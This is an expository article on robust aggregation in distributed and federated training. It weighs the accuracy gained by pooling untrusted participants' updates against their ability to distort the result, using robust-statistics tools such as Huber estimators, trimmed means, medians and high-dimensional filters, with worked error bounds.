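# The trade-off between learning from untrusted collaborators and resisting their influence in distributed training

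## What pooling updates gives a learner and what it exposes

Distributed training fits one machine-learning model using the computers, and often the data, of several parties. Each party uses its own examples to compute a proposed change to the model, and the group merges the proposals. The parties may be machines in one datacenter, hospitals that want to keep patient records in-house, or phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the phone version federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Photos and typed text stay on the phone, which sends out only the proposed change.

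Some groups now open their training runs to strangers. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model that peers trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text) over ordinary internet links. Peers joined and left as they liked. About twenty took part, each with eight datacenter-grade GPUs, according to Clark (2026) in *ImportAI 449*. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributor nodes, most using consumer graphics cards, trained a smaller model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days.

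A participant computes updates on its own data and sends them to a server or to its peers. There are n participants, each holding m examples. An update is the gradient or change in model weights that a participant sends in one round. A participant is untrusted if the learner cannot verify its honesty, so an untrusted participant may still be honest. A hostile participant may send anything. The learner wants the untrusted participants' updates, but using them in any way gives their senders some influence over the result.

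### One round of training

With a server, a round runs as follows. The server sends the current model, a long list of numbers θ, to the participants. Each participant computes the gradient of its average error on its own examples, that is, the direction in which a small change of θ raises the error fastest, and sends it back. The server applies an aggregation rule F, a function that turns all the received updates into one, and moves the model a small step the opposite way:

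θ_new = θ − γ · F(g₁, …, gₙ)

Here gᵢ is participant i's gradient and γ is the step size. The server sends out θ_new and the next round begins. In McMahan and colleagues' scheme, F is a mean weighted by the number of examples each participant holds, which is the plain mean when everyone holds m. They point out that averaging the gradients and then taking a step gives the same model as having each participant take the step alone and then averaging the models. The second method lets participants take many steps between rounds, which reduces communication.

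Peers can also train a model without a server. *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) analyses an algorithm in which every participant keeps its own copy of the model. Each participant computes a gradient at its copy, fetches its neighbours' copies, replaces its own with a weighted average of them all, and then applies its gradient. The weight Wᵢⱼ that participant i gives to participant j is zero if the two are not connected. The paper describes this weight as encoding "how much node j can affect node i". The phrase is meant to describe the network, but it also describes the problem, because j can mislead i through the same weight that lets i learn from j.

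*A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) notes that most work on training with a server assumes the server is trustworthy. There is good reason to exclude malicious servers, since one could easily manipulate participants who accept whatever model it sends them.

### What a participant gains

Suppose first that all participants draw their examples from the same source, and that they want to estimate a mean. One example has variance σ², so the average of m independent examples has variance σ²/m. A participant on its own can't do fundamentally better than this; Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, cite a lower bound of the same order. Now average the n local averages. The variances of independent quantities add, and dividing a sum by n divides its variance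 by n², so the result has variance

(1/n²) · n · (σ²/m) = σ²/(nm).

The typical error, the square root of this, falls as 1/√(nm). A gradient is also an average over examples, so the same argument applies to each coordinate of the gradient in training. Lian and colleagues proved the corresponding speed-up for their peer-to-peer algorithm. Over a long enough run, the number of gradients each participant must compute to reach a given accuracy is inversely proportional to n.

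A small example will serve from here on. Ten participants each hold one reading of the same temperature. The true value is 20 degrees, and each reading is off by an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Anyone who relies on their own reading has an error variance of 1. Anyone who uses the average of all ten has an error variance of 0.1, or a typical error of about 0.32 degrees. (The independence matters. If all ten thermometers came from one faulty batch, averaging would leave the shared error where it was.)

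Neural networks are more complicated than means, but pooling can improve them too. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks on separate samples of 600 handwritten digits, starting both from the same random weights, and then averaged the weights. The averaged network had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either original network. When the two networks started from different random weights, the averaged network performed badly. In distributed training, participants share a starting point because they all begin each round from the model the server has just sent.

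Besides more examples of the kind a participant already has, the other participants often provide information it could not get by collecting more data itself. A phone's data reflect one user's habits, and a hospital that has never admitted a patient with some rare disease will not learn to recognise it from its own files, however many it has. The extent to which honest participants' data, and therefore their gradients, differ is called heterogeneity. It makes the other participants' updates more valuable to a learner that needs to handle cases outside its own experience, but it also means that an honest update can look odd to the participant who receives it.

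### What one hostile participant can do to an average

Suppose the tenth participant in the temperature example is hostile and wants the group to believe that the temperature is 100 degrees. If the nine honest readings add up to 180.9, the hostile participant reports 1000 − 180.9 = 819.1, and the average of the ten numbers is exactly 100. It could produce any other average just as easily.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general statement. Take any aggregation rule that is a linear combination of the updates,

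F(V₁, …, Vₙ) = w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ,

with every weight wᵢ different from zero, and let U be any vector. Then a single hostile participant can make the rule return U. The proof is one line of algebra. If participant n is the hostile one, it sends

Vₙ = (1/wₙ) · (U − w₁V₁ − … − wₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁),

and when the server forms the combination, the honest terms cancel and U remains. A smaller weight doesn't prevent this, since the sender only has to make its vector longer. A weight of zero would, but to set it the server has to know who is hostile.

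A hostile participant can replace the model θ with any other model θ* in one round of training. It picks U = (θ − θ*)/γ, and the next step produces θ*.

The lemma's proof assumes that the hostile participant sees what the others send before choosing its own vector. Without that knowledge, the attack mainly loses precision. If the participant guesses that nine honest readings will sum to about 180 degrees, it can send 820 and still bring the average within a few tenths of a degree of 100. The proof also assumes that the server accepts every vector, though a reading above 800 degrees would not be hard to spot. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same point about the very large gradients that the attack requires. But a server that rejects implausible vectors no longer computes a linear combination, so the lemma does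 not cover it.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, warn that a hostile participant can do significant damage even with messages of moderate size, which are hard to detect. Suppose one of the ten participants is hostile and reports 23 degrees, which is three standard deviations too high but could be an honest participant's unlucky reading. This moves the average by 0.3 degrees, so the expected squared error is 0.3² = 0.09 from the lie plus 0.09 from the nine honest readings, or 0.18 in total. That is nearly double the 0.1 of an honest group, but less than a fifth of the 1 that each participant would have had alone. The lie would have to be off by about nine and a half degrees before an honest participant would have done better to ignore everyone. A hostile member therefore does not by itself cancel the benefit of pooling, but it can ruin a plain average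 because nothing limits the size of the lie.

### Ways of being a bad participant

Researchers usually call a participant that may send anything "Byzantine", after a 1982 paper by Lamport and colleagues on unreliable components in computer systems. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) applies the term to software bugs, defective hardware, lost messages, hacked machines, and machines that behave correctly but hold maliciously labelled data. Theorists like to assume that messages can be arbitrary because a defence that works under that assumption withstands all of these problems. But when judging how exposed a learner is, it helps to consider each one separately.

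A faulty participant can harm training unintentionally. For example, its processor may return wrong results without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *TrainSDC* (2026) explains that the wrong values can pass through the gradient into the model while the loss looks normal. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) examined machines flagged as unhealthy in a production fleet and found that, within one training step, the error in the gradient was small compared with the gradient itself. Broken hardware can still harm a long run, but it doesn't use the other participants' updates to compute a vector that cancels them, as an attacker could.

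*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition in which fully hostile participants may depart from the algorithm, collude, and read everything that passes between the honest participants and the server.

Data poisoning is an intermediate case. The poisoner follows the protocol exactly, but on data that someone corrupted before training started. Everything it sends is a real gradient of the loss function, and it can't change its plan during training. In the temperature example, this participant must report a real reading but may hold the thermometer over a radiator. It can't report 819 degrees, so the lemma no longer applies.

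A single arbitrary vector can destroy the plain mean of participants' updates, but the mean can be close to optimal when attackers can only mislabel their training examples. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this weaker attack in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. An example is intruders in an organisation's email system marking spam as legitimate to spoil its filter. They assume that mislabelling can push a gradient only a bounded distance from the true one, prove that the bound holds for a simple classifier, and check it by experiment for neural networks. Under that assumption, and when the honest data are heterogeneous enough, the mean's error is within a constant factor of the best achievable, whatever fraction of the participants is poisoned.

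Boudou and colleagues compared participants who only poison their data with participants who can send arbitrary vectors, under the same defence. They measured how far the trained model's loss can shift when one honest example changes, which bounds the gap between performance on the training data and on new data. Let f be the number of bad participants out of n. If they only poison their data, they add a term that grows like f/(n − f). If they can send arbitrary vectors and make up at least a third of the group, the term is at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)), which grows without bound as f approaches half of n. The proof relies on hostile participants watching the traffic and switching tactics when one honest example differs, which participants who only poison data cannot do. Boudou and colleagues have no matching lower bound for groups with less than a third bad participants, so a strict gap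 between the two threats remains unproven there.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in personalized systems, where each participant ends up with its own model, every attack through gradients has a counterpart through data, provided that the system has a certain standard guarantee of learning accurately from honest data. A participant that controls only its own data can therefore be considered safe only if something also limits what that data can be.

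An untargeted attack makes the model generally worse, much like a denial of service, while a targeted attack changes the output only on inputs the attacker has picked. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) calls targeted attacks much weaker because they affect only a subset of inputs. They do lower average accuracy less, but a learner is most likely to watch that figure and so may miss them, and a targeted attack can do more harm to a patient whose scan is in the chosen subset. The example of the ten readings can't show this distinction because a single number can't be wrong for only some inputs, as a model with billions of weights can.

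### Between using nobody and averaging everybody

A participant that ignores all updates but its own can't be misled by others, but its error variance stays at σ²/m. Yin and colleagues mention an even safer scheme, a server that always returns zero, which no attacker can influence but which is useless. A participant that averages everybody's updates reduces its variance to σ²/(nm) if all are honest, but a single dishonest participant can distort the average without limit.

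If the group's result is a plain average, relying on it a little less still lets a hostile participant control the answer. Allouah and colleagues call the weight that a participant gives to the group's result, rather than its own, the collaboration level λ, which runs from 0 to 1. Blending the average with one's own reading still gives a linear combination, so at λ = ½ the hostile participant in the temperature example can put the answer wherever it likes by exaggerating twice as much as before. Allouah and colleagues therefore blend the participant's own estimate with the output of a robust rule, which limits what a minority can do to the result.

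Such rules have to be non-linear, and they have to give up some of the gain from averaging in exchange for the limit they impose. In robust statistics, efficiency measures how much of that gain survives on clean data, and the breakdown point measures how large a share of bad inputs it takes to push the result arbitrarily far. Raynal and Troncoso (2024) argue in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* that the two prevalent families of robust rules cannot eliminate the risk of manipulation without also preventing participants from learning from one another. Even if that is right, the risk may still be bounded, and in the example of the three-degree lie, accepting a bounded risk was better than working alone. The question is how tightly a rule can bound the risk, and how much of the tenfold gain it has to give up to do so.

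## Efficiency against resistance in robust statistics

Statisticians faced this problem long before distributed training existed, because one bad measurement can spoil an average just as one hostile participant can. Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, reviewed about a century of rules for discarding readings far from the rest. He complained that nobody had explained what the rules were meant to achieve, and suggested treating a rule as a fire insurance policy. The premium is the percentage increase in the estimate's variance when all the readings are good, and the protection is the reduction in squared error when some are bad. There is always some premium, because good readings occasionally fall far from the rest by chance, and discarding them loses information.

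Anscombe analyzed a simple rule that drops the reading farthest from the average if it lies more than C standard deviations away, then averages the rest. In a large sample, a premium of 2% corresponds to C = 3.14, and the rule then drops fewer than two good readings in a thousand. It misses a reading that is wrong by 5.1 standard deviations about one time in fifty, but misses one that is wrong by only 3.1 about half the time. Halving the premium to 1% raises C to 3.37, and the error that the rule misses one time in fifty grows to 5.4 standard deviations. A small premium therefore protects against large errors, but moderate errors often get through at either setting.

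For ten readings, Anscombe's formula puts the 2% cutoff at about 3.0 standard deviations. In the example of the ten thermometers, each with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the rule drops only the reading farthest from the average, which is the hostile one of 819 degrees. A rule that dropped every reading beyond the cutoff would discard all ten, because the hostile reading raises the average to 100 and leaves every honest reading about 80 degrees away from it.

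The rule also depends on knowing the standard deviation. Anscombe considered three readings whose standard deviation must be estimated from the readings themselves. At a premium of 2%, one reading must be wrong by 79 standard deviations before the rule has an even chance of removing it. He called the rule "utterly useless and absurd" in that case.

### Limiting the pull of each reading

A cutoff gives a reading full weight up to some distance and none beyond it. *Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973) describes simulations in which such rules did about as well as the best alternatives when the bad readings were distant and clearly separate from the rest. They did considerably worse when moderately large errors were somewhat more common than in a normal distribution.

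In 1964 Peter Huber had proposed a smoother compromise, together with a model of bad data that statisticians still use. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, writes the model as

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH.

Good readings follow Φ, here a normal distribution centred on the true value, and bad readings follow H, which can be any distribution. Each reading comes from Φ with probability 1 − ε and from H with probability ε, so ε is the expected share of bad data. If the true value is zero, the mean of the resulting mixture F is ε times the mean of H, which has no upper limit.

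Huber's estimator is the value T at which the readings' pulls cancel out:

Σ ψ(xᵢ − T) = 0, where ψ(u) = u if |u| ≤ k, and ψ(u) = k or −k beyond that.

Without a cap, each reading pulls in proportion to its distance from T, and the balance point is the mean. With a very small k, every reading pulls equally hard, so only whether it is above or below T matters, and the balance point is the median. With k in between, nearby readings pull as they do for the mean and distant ones as they do for the median. In the temperature example with k = 1.14, a report of 819 degrees pulls no harder than one 1.14 degrees above T, and it raises the estimate by about 0.17 degrees.

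Huber chose k by a worst-case criterion. He supposed that H is symmetric, so that bad readings scatter the estimate without pushing it to one side, and looked for the estimator whose variance is smallest under the worst such H. The solution is the estimator above, with a k that depends on ε through

1/(1 − ε) = 2Φ(k) − 1 + 2φ(k)/k,

where φ is the normal density. For ε = 0.1 this gives k = 1.14. Its variance on clean data is then 8% above the mean's, which is the premium. Under the worst symmetric contamination of 10%, its variance is 1.49 times that of the mean on clean data, compared with 1.94 times for the median and no limit for the mean. A hostile participant has no reason to lie symmetrically, though, so a low variance is only half of what a learner needs.

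### Why a cap on influence costs efficiency

Hampel's own approach begins with the effect of a single reading. Let T(F) be the value that an estimator returns when the data have distribution F, and let Δₓ be the distribution that puts everything at the point x. The influence function is

IF(x) = lim (t→0) [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t.

Adding a reading x to a sample of n moves the estimate by roughly IF(x)/n, where IF is the estimator's influence function. For the mean of data centred on zero, IF(x) = x, so the effect grows without limit as x moves away from zero. For the median of normal data with a standard deviation of 1, IF(x) is about 1.25 if x lies above the centre and −1.25 if it lies below, however far away x is. Hampel called the largest absolute value of the influence function the gross-error sensitivity, written γ*.

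The same function determines the estimator's efficiency. In large samples the variance of the estimate is the average of IF(x)² over the good data, divided by n. A learner therefore wants a function whose average square and whose peak are both small. A function that is zero everywhere would achieve both, but it belongs to an estimator that ignores the data, such as the server that always returns zero. An estimator that is to follow the true value when it changes has to satisfy, for normal data with unit variance,

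E[x · IF(x)] = 1.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

1 = (E[x · IF(x)])² ≤ E[x²] · E[IF(x)²] = E[IF(x)²],

with equality only if IF(x) = x, which is the mean. Every other influence function has a higher variance. If a rule flattens the function for distant readings, the function has to rise more steeply near the centre to keep E[x · IF(x)] equal to 1. Ordinary noise in good readings then moves the estimate more than it would move the mean.

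Hampel asked which estimator has the lowest variance among those whose γ* stays under a given cap. For normal data it is again Huber's, whose defining function is linear up to a limit k and constant beyond it. A stricter cap requires a lower k. Loh gives a lower bound of 1/(2φ(0)), about 1.25, for the γ* of any estimator defined by an equation like Huber's, and only the median reaches it.

### How much bad data a rule can take

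The influence function describes the effect of a tiny amount of contamination, so it can't show when a rule will fail completely. The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad readings that can push the result arbitrarily far. A single bad reading can do this to the mean, so the mean's breakdown point goes to zero as the sample grows. The breakdown point is one half for the median and for Huber's estimator with a fixed scale. If Huber's estimate T moved far from an honest majority, every honest reading would pull it back with the full force k, and no bad reading could pull harder than that.

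If adding a constant to every reading adds the same constant to a rule's answer, that rule cannot withstand corruption of half the readings. Suppose half the readings are around 20 degrees and the other half are around 1,020. Either half could be the uncorrupted one, and there is no way to tell which from the readings alone.

The 10% trimmed mean, another common compromise, drops the lowest and highest tenths of the readings and averages the rest. The textbook section *Robust estimators* gives its variance on normal data as about 1.06σ²/n, 6% more than the ordinary mean's. Its breakdown point is 10%, because if more than a tenth of the readings are bad and all of them are too high, some stay in the average.

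The table compares the rules on large samples of normal data with a standard deviation of 1. Efficiency is the mean's variance divided by the rule's. The last column shows the furthest that bad data can push each estimate when it makes up 10% of the sample. The two Huber rows apply when the learner knows the standard deviation.

| Rule | Variance on clean data (mean = 1) | Efficiency | Largest influence γ* | Breakdown point | Worst bias at ε = 0.1 |
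|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 100% | no limit | 0% | no limit |
| Huber, k = 1.5 | 1.04 | 96% | 1.73 | 50% | 0.19 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.06 | 94% | 1.60 | 10% | 0.21 |
| Huber, k = 1.14 | 1.08 | 92% | 1.53 | 50% | 0.17 |
| Median | 1.57 | 64% | 1.25 | 50% | 0.14 |

The median's efficiency is 2/π, or about 64%, so the median of 100 readings is about as precise as the mean of 64 readings. The median has the smallest worst-case bias, but the advantage is slight. Martin and Zamar (1993), in *Efficiency-Constrained Bias-Robust Estimation of Location*, looked for the estimator with the smallest worst-case bias at a required level of efficiency and found that it was very nearly Huber's. They concluded that raising the efficiency from 64% to between 90% and 95% adds relatively little bias. This fits the table, where going from the median to Huber's estimator with k = 1.14 adds 0.03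 standard deviations of bias.

The trimmed mean shows why γ* alone is not a safe guide. It has a lower γ* than Huber's estimator with k = 1.5, yet 10% bad data can bias it more. For small ε, the worst bias is roughly ε times γ*, which at 10% would give 0.16 for the trimmed mean instead of the actual 0.21. Loh repeats a rule of thumb from a textbook by Hampel and colleagues that this approximation is quite accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point. The trimmed mean's breakdown point is 10%, so the approximation is quite accurate only up to about 2.5% bad data, and the estimator can fail altogether just above 10%.

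These premiums also depend on the good data being exactly normal, which Hampel thought was almost never true. He collected estimates of the rate of gross errors in ordinary data and concluded that 5–10% seemed to be the rule. He also cited a calculation by the statistician John Tukey in which a tenth of the readings come from a normal distribution with three times the usual spread. The mean's efficiency then falls to about 70%, below the median's, while a 6% trimmed mean stays above roughly 95%.

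Hampel's example has ten readings, each the difference in the extra sleep that two drugs gave a patient. Textbooks had long used the data set to illustrate normally distributed data. Nine of the differences lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58, the 10% trimmed mean 1.40 and the median 1.30. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 2.46 for the mean and from 0.85 to 1.95 for the trimmed mean, so the trimmed mean gave the more precise answer on these data, although it is supposedly less efficient. In practice, resistance may not reduce precision even when nobody is hostile, provided that the distant readings are mistakes. If the distant readings are correct and matter to the learner, the comparison no longer holds. Hampel warned against using robust methods to estimate an average income, where a few very large true values belong in the answer.

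### The bias that more data cannot remove

The worst that bad data can do to a median is to lie entirely on one side. Suppose a share ε of the readings lies far above all the others. Half of all readings must fall below the median b, and those are all good ones, so with the true value at zero

(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2.

For ε = 0.1, Φ(b) = 1/1.8 ≈ 0.556 and b ≈ 0.14. If 10% of the thermometers give false readings, they can shift the median by about 0.14 degrees, whether there are a hundred thermometers or a million, because a larger sample reduces only the random part of the error.

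A cleverer estimator can't remove this bias, because two different true values can produce exactly the same contaminated data. Take two normal densities f₁ and f₂ with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres lie a distance δ apart. At each point choose the higher of the two and scale the result down:

g(x) = (1 − ε) · max(f₁(x), f₂(x)).

Since g is nowhere below (1 − ε)f₁, an adversary can turn good data from f₁ into g just by adding bad data where g is higher. The same is true of f₂. The only remaining requirement is that g be a proper distribution, with a total area of 1. The area under the higher of the two curves is 2Φ(δ/2), so the condition is

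(1 − ε) · 2Φ(δ/2) = 1.

This is the equation for the median's bias, with δ/2 in place of b. For ε = 0.1, the two centres can be 0.28 apart. Even unlimited data can't distinguish a true temperature of 19.86 degrees with some false high readings from one of 20.14 degrees with some false low readings. Any rule's answer is at least 0.14 degrees off in one of the two cases, so no rule can guarantee a smaller error than the median's worst case.

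The size of this unavoidable error depends on what the learner knows about honest data. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that the error is proportional to ε for normally distributed data. If the learner knows only that the variance is bounded, the error can be of order √ε, because honest data may then contain rare, distant values that affect the true mean, and an adversary can remove or imitate them. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, these errors are about 0.01 and 0.1 standard deviations respectively. If the learner can assume nothing about the honest data, the adversary can erase all information about the mean.

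### What happens in many dimensions

An update to a model is a list of d numbers, where d may be in the billions. Taking the median of each coordinate separately keeps each one within about 0.14 standard deviations of the truth at ε = 0.1. But if all d coordinates are off by 0.14, the whole vector is off by 0.14√d, which is 14 for d = 10,000. The best possible error is of order ε in any dimension. The Tukey median achieves this by finding a point that is a good estimate in every direction at once, but the number of directions makes it impractical to compute when d is large.

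Discarding vectors far from the centre doesn't solve the problem. In 10,000 dimensions with unit variance, an honest vector typically lies about √10,000 = 100 from the true mean, because small deviations in each coordinate add up. An adversary can place all its vectors 100 from the mean in the same direction. Their distance isn't unusual, but with ε = 0.1 they move the mean by 10. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, can also have an error of order ε√d in such a case.

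In 2016 two groups independently found efficient ways around this. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, used the fact that outliers which move the mean must also stretch the data. If a fraction ε of the vectors shifts the mean by s in some direction, those vectors lie on average s/ε away in that direction, and they add at least

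ε · (s/ε)² = s²/ε

to the variance there. In the example, s = 10 and ε = 0.1, so the variance in that direction rises by about 1,000 where honest data would give 1.

Their filter computes the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance in that direction is close to what honest data would show, it returns the ordinary mean. Otherwise it removes vectors that lie unusually far out in that direction and starts again. It doesn't have to find every bad vector, because bad vectors can't move the mean far without also increasing the variance in some direction. For normal data with a known spread, the error is of order ε√log(1/ε), regardless of dimension.

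Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, also used the directions of greatest variance. Their algorithm removes distant outliers, splits the space into a high-variance half and a low-variance half, and takes the mean in the low-variance half. It repeats these steps in the high-variance half until one dimension remains, where it takes the median. The error grows with dimension only as √log d, and their program handled 5,000 points in 500 dimensions within a couple of seconds on a laptop.

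The first filters tolerated only a tiny share of bad data and needed too many samples for large problems. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reduced both problems and reported errors almost indistinguishable from sampling noise, while other methods' errors grew with the dimension. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) cut the running time to nearly the time needed to read the data.

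It is less clear how much of this carries over to large models. To reach an error near ε, the guarantees for such data require on the order of d/ε² vectors. Plain averaging needs as many even when all the data are honest, since its error with n vectors is about √(d/n). For a model with a million weights and ε = 0.1, that is roughly a hundred million vectors, whereas the 72-billion-parameter run with strangers had about twenty peers. Using the filter also requires knowing how much honest data vary. In principle, then, resistance need not sacrifice more accuracy as the dimension grows, but the guarantees don't apply with so few participants.

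### When the bad data can respond to the rule

A hostile participant can choose its update to suit the aggregation rule. Anscombe assumed that whatever spoils one reading is unrelated to the true value and to the other readings. In Huber's model, the contaminating distribution H may be as unfavourable as possible, but the bad readings are drawn from it independently of the good ones. Diakonikolas and Kane use a stronger adversary, who inspects all the samples, removes up to a share ε of them and puts arbitrary points in their place. A hostile participant falls between Huber's model and theirs, since it may see the others' updates before sending its own but usually can't choose which honest updates to delete.

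The filters keep their guarantees against the stronger adversary, but Anscombe's rule does poorly against someone who knows the cutoff. With ten thermometers and a 2% premium, the rule drops a reading only if it is at least about 3.0 degrees from the average. A liar who reports 23 degrees, three above the true temperature, also raises the average, so the false reading is only about 2.7 degrees from it. The rule keeps that reading roughly 85% of the time. It does protect against a reading of 819 degrees, but an intelligent liar would not send one.

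A trimmed mean limits how far even a well-chosen false reading can move the estimate. With ten readings, it drops the highest and the lowest, so a hostile participant aiming high can at most make the rule average the top eight of the nine honest readings. This raises the estimate by about 0.19 degrees on average and gives an expected squared error of about 0.15, compared with 0.1 for the plain mean of ten honest readings. If the participant knows the true temperature and sees the other nine readings first, it can push the estimate in whichever direction the honest errors already lean. The expected squared error then rises to about 0.25, still a quarter of that of a single honest reading.

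## When more collaborators still reduce error despite a hostile share

If 10% of readings are false, they can shift the median by up to 0.14 standard deviations of the honest readings, however many thermometers there are. The largest possible shift is smaller if each participant sends the average of many readings instead of a single one. The average of m honest readings has a standard deviation of σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of a single honest reading, so the median can shift by at most 0.14σ/√m.

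This section assumes that all honest participants draw their examples from the same distribution. When their distributions differ, a further error remains even with unlimited data, as *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) notes.

### The two terms of the error

Yin and colleagues worked out how close training can get to the best model parameters when a share α of the n participants is hostile. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of dimensions, the error is

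α/√m + 1/√(nm).

(The paper swaps n and m.) The second term is the ordinary sampling error of the pooled data, which falls as participants join. The first term is the bias that the hostile participants cause. It stays the same as long as newcomers are hostile at the same rate, and only more examples per participant can reduce it.

If the number of hostile participants f stays fixed instead, α = f/n shrinks as honest participants join, and the first term falls faster than the second. The two terms are equal when f = √n. Ten hostile participants among 100 therefore add about as much error as sampling does, and so do 100 among 10,000.

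Yin and colleagues reached this rate with a trimmed mean of each coordinate of the updates. Their proof requires that very large gradient values be exponentially rare and that the server trim at least a share α from each end. The trimmed share then takes the place of α in the error bound, so a server that trims 30% from each end when 10% of participants are hostile triples the bias term in its bound. The coordinate-wise median doesn't need an estimate of α and works under weaker assumptions (gradients with bounded variance and skewness), but it adds a third term of order 1/m because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. For an average of m examples, that difference is about 1/√m of the average's standard deviation, which is itself of order 1/√m. The extra term doesn't matter if each participant has at least as many examples as there are participants.

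These results are for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere and have a single minimum. Neural network losses generally don't have this shape. For them, Yin and colleagues prove only that training reaches a point where the true gradient is about as small as the rate above, and the model at that point may still be poor.

No algorithm can improve on this rate in general. The average of m normal readings contains all the information the readings hold about their mean, so the earlier argument with two overlapping normal curves applies to the participants' averages. When α = 0.1, two true values 0.28σ/√m apart can produce identical reports. Yin and colleagues proved the matching lower bound for normal data in d dimensions, α/√m + √(d/(nm)), in a slightly different setting where each participant is hostile with probability α.

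They also tried the median and the trimmed mean on 60,000 handwritten digits, split at random among 40 machines. Two machines had false labels, with every digit y replaced by 9 − y. A simple classifier trained by plain averaging reached 88.0% accuracy without the false labels and 76.8% with them. With the false labels, the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. Peng and colleagues' defence of the plain mean against mislabelled data doesn't cover this case, because it needs honest participants whose data differ considerably, and here the data were split at random. The theory also allows stronger attacks than two machines flipping labels.

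### Pooling compared with learning alone

Suppose each participant has m = 100 examples with σ = 1. A participant working alone has an error of 1/√100 = 0.10. The table compares this with the error from pooling. The middle column uses the rate above with all constants set to 1. The last column gives the typical error of the median of the participants' averages when the data are normally distributed and every hostile report is far too high.

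| Participants | Hostile share | α/√m + 1/√(nm) | Median of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (alone) | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.01 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.02 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 40% | 0.05 | 0.098 |
| Unlimited | 10% | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| Unlimited | 40% | 0.04 | 0.097 |

With 10% hostile participants, pooling cuts the error to about a fifth, and going from 100 participants to an unlimited number reduces it only a little further. At 40%, the constants matter a lot. The rate suggests that pooling still halves the error, but the median does hardly better than one participant alone. A better rule wouldn't help much, since by the two-curve argument the unavoidable bias is 0.097 for any rule that uses only the untrusted reports. At a hostile share of about 41%, this bias is already as large as the typical error of working alone.

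We can safely claim that pooling still reduces error under attack when the hostile minority is small, but not for every hostile minority, even though the formula stays finite up to a hostile share of one half.

### When honest data contain rare, extreme values

The bias is larger if the learner knows only that the honest data have limited variance. Suppose one example in a thousand has the value 31.6 and the rest are zero, so the variance is about 1 and the mean is about 0.032. With 100 examples each, nearly 10% of participants hold at least one of these rare values. If 10% of participants are hostile, they can invent such values when the honest data have none. The server can't distinguish the invented values from real ones, so it can't tell whether the true mean is 0.032 or zero.

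In general the rare value is √(m/α) standard deviations in size and occurs with frequency α/m, so it contributes σ√(α/m) to the mean. The squared error is then of order ασ²/m, compared with α²σ²/m for normal data. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, proved this lower bound together with the sampling error. For a single number, the two add up to

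σ²·α/m + σ²/(nm) = ((f + 1)/n) · σ²/m.

Allouah and colleagues compare this with the σ²/m of a participant alone. With 100 participants, ten of them hostile, the factor is 11/100. In the example above, the typical error is then about 0.033, which is worse than the 0.02 for well-behaved data but a third of the 0.10 for a participant alone.

Zhu and colleagues also studied models with many parameters, where the median and the trimmed mean of each coordinate have an extra factor of √d in their error in the worst case. Filters like those in the previous section avoid most of this increase, and the versions with the best rates come within logarithmic factors of the lower bound. It isn't known whether those versions withstand hostile shares up to one half. For problems in which only s of the d parameters matter, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) gives an error of about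 √(s·log d/(nm)) + α√(s/m), which depends on d only logarithmically.

The gap between the α² and α floors was closed by Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*. They estimate a single mean from participants who also add noise to protect their data, but the cost of contamination separates from the cost of privacy when everyone has the same number of examples and the same privacy requirement. If the honest data have v bounded moments (v = 2 means a bounded variance, and a higher v means fewer extreme values), contamination adds a squared error of order

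(α/m)^(2−2/v) or α²/m, whichever is larger.

With v = 2 this is α/m. With v = 4 and m = 100, the second expression is larger once the hostile share exceeds about 1%, and the floor is the same as for normal data. The pessimistic floor therefore applies to data with very heavy tails or to very small hostile shares. For the related problem of estimating category frequencies, *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) aims for an error of α·√(log(1/α)/m), which is the normal-data floor multiplied by a logarithmic factor.

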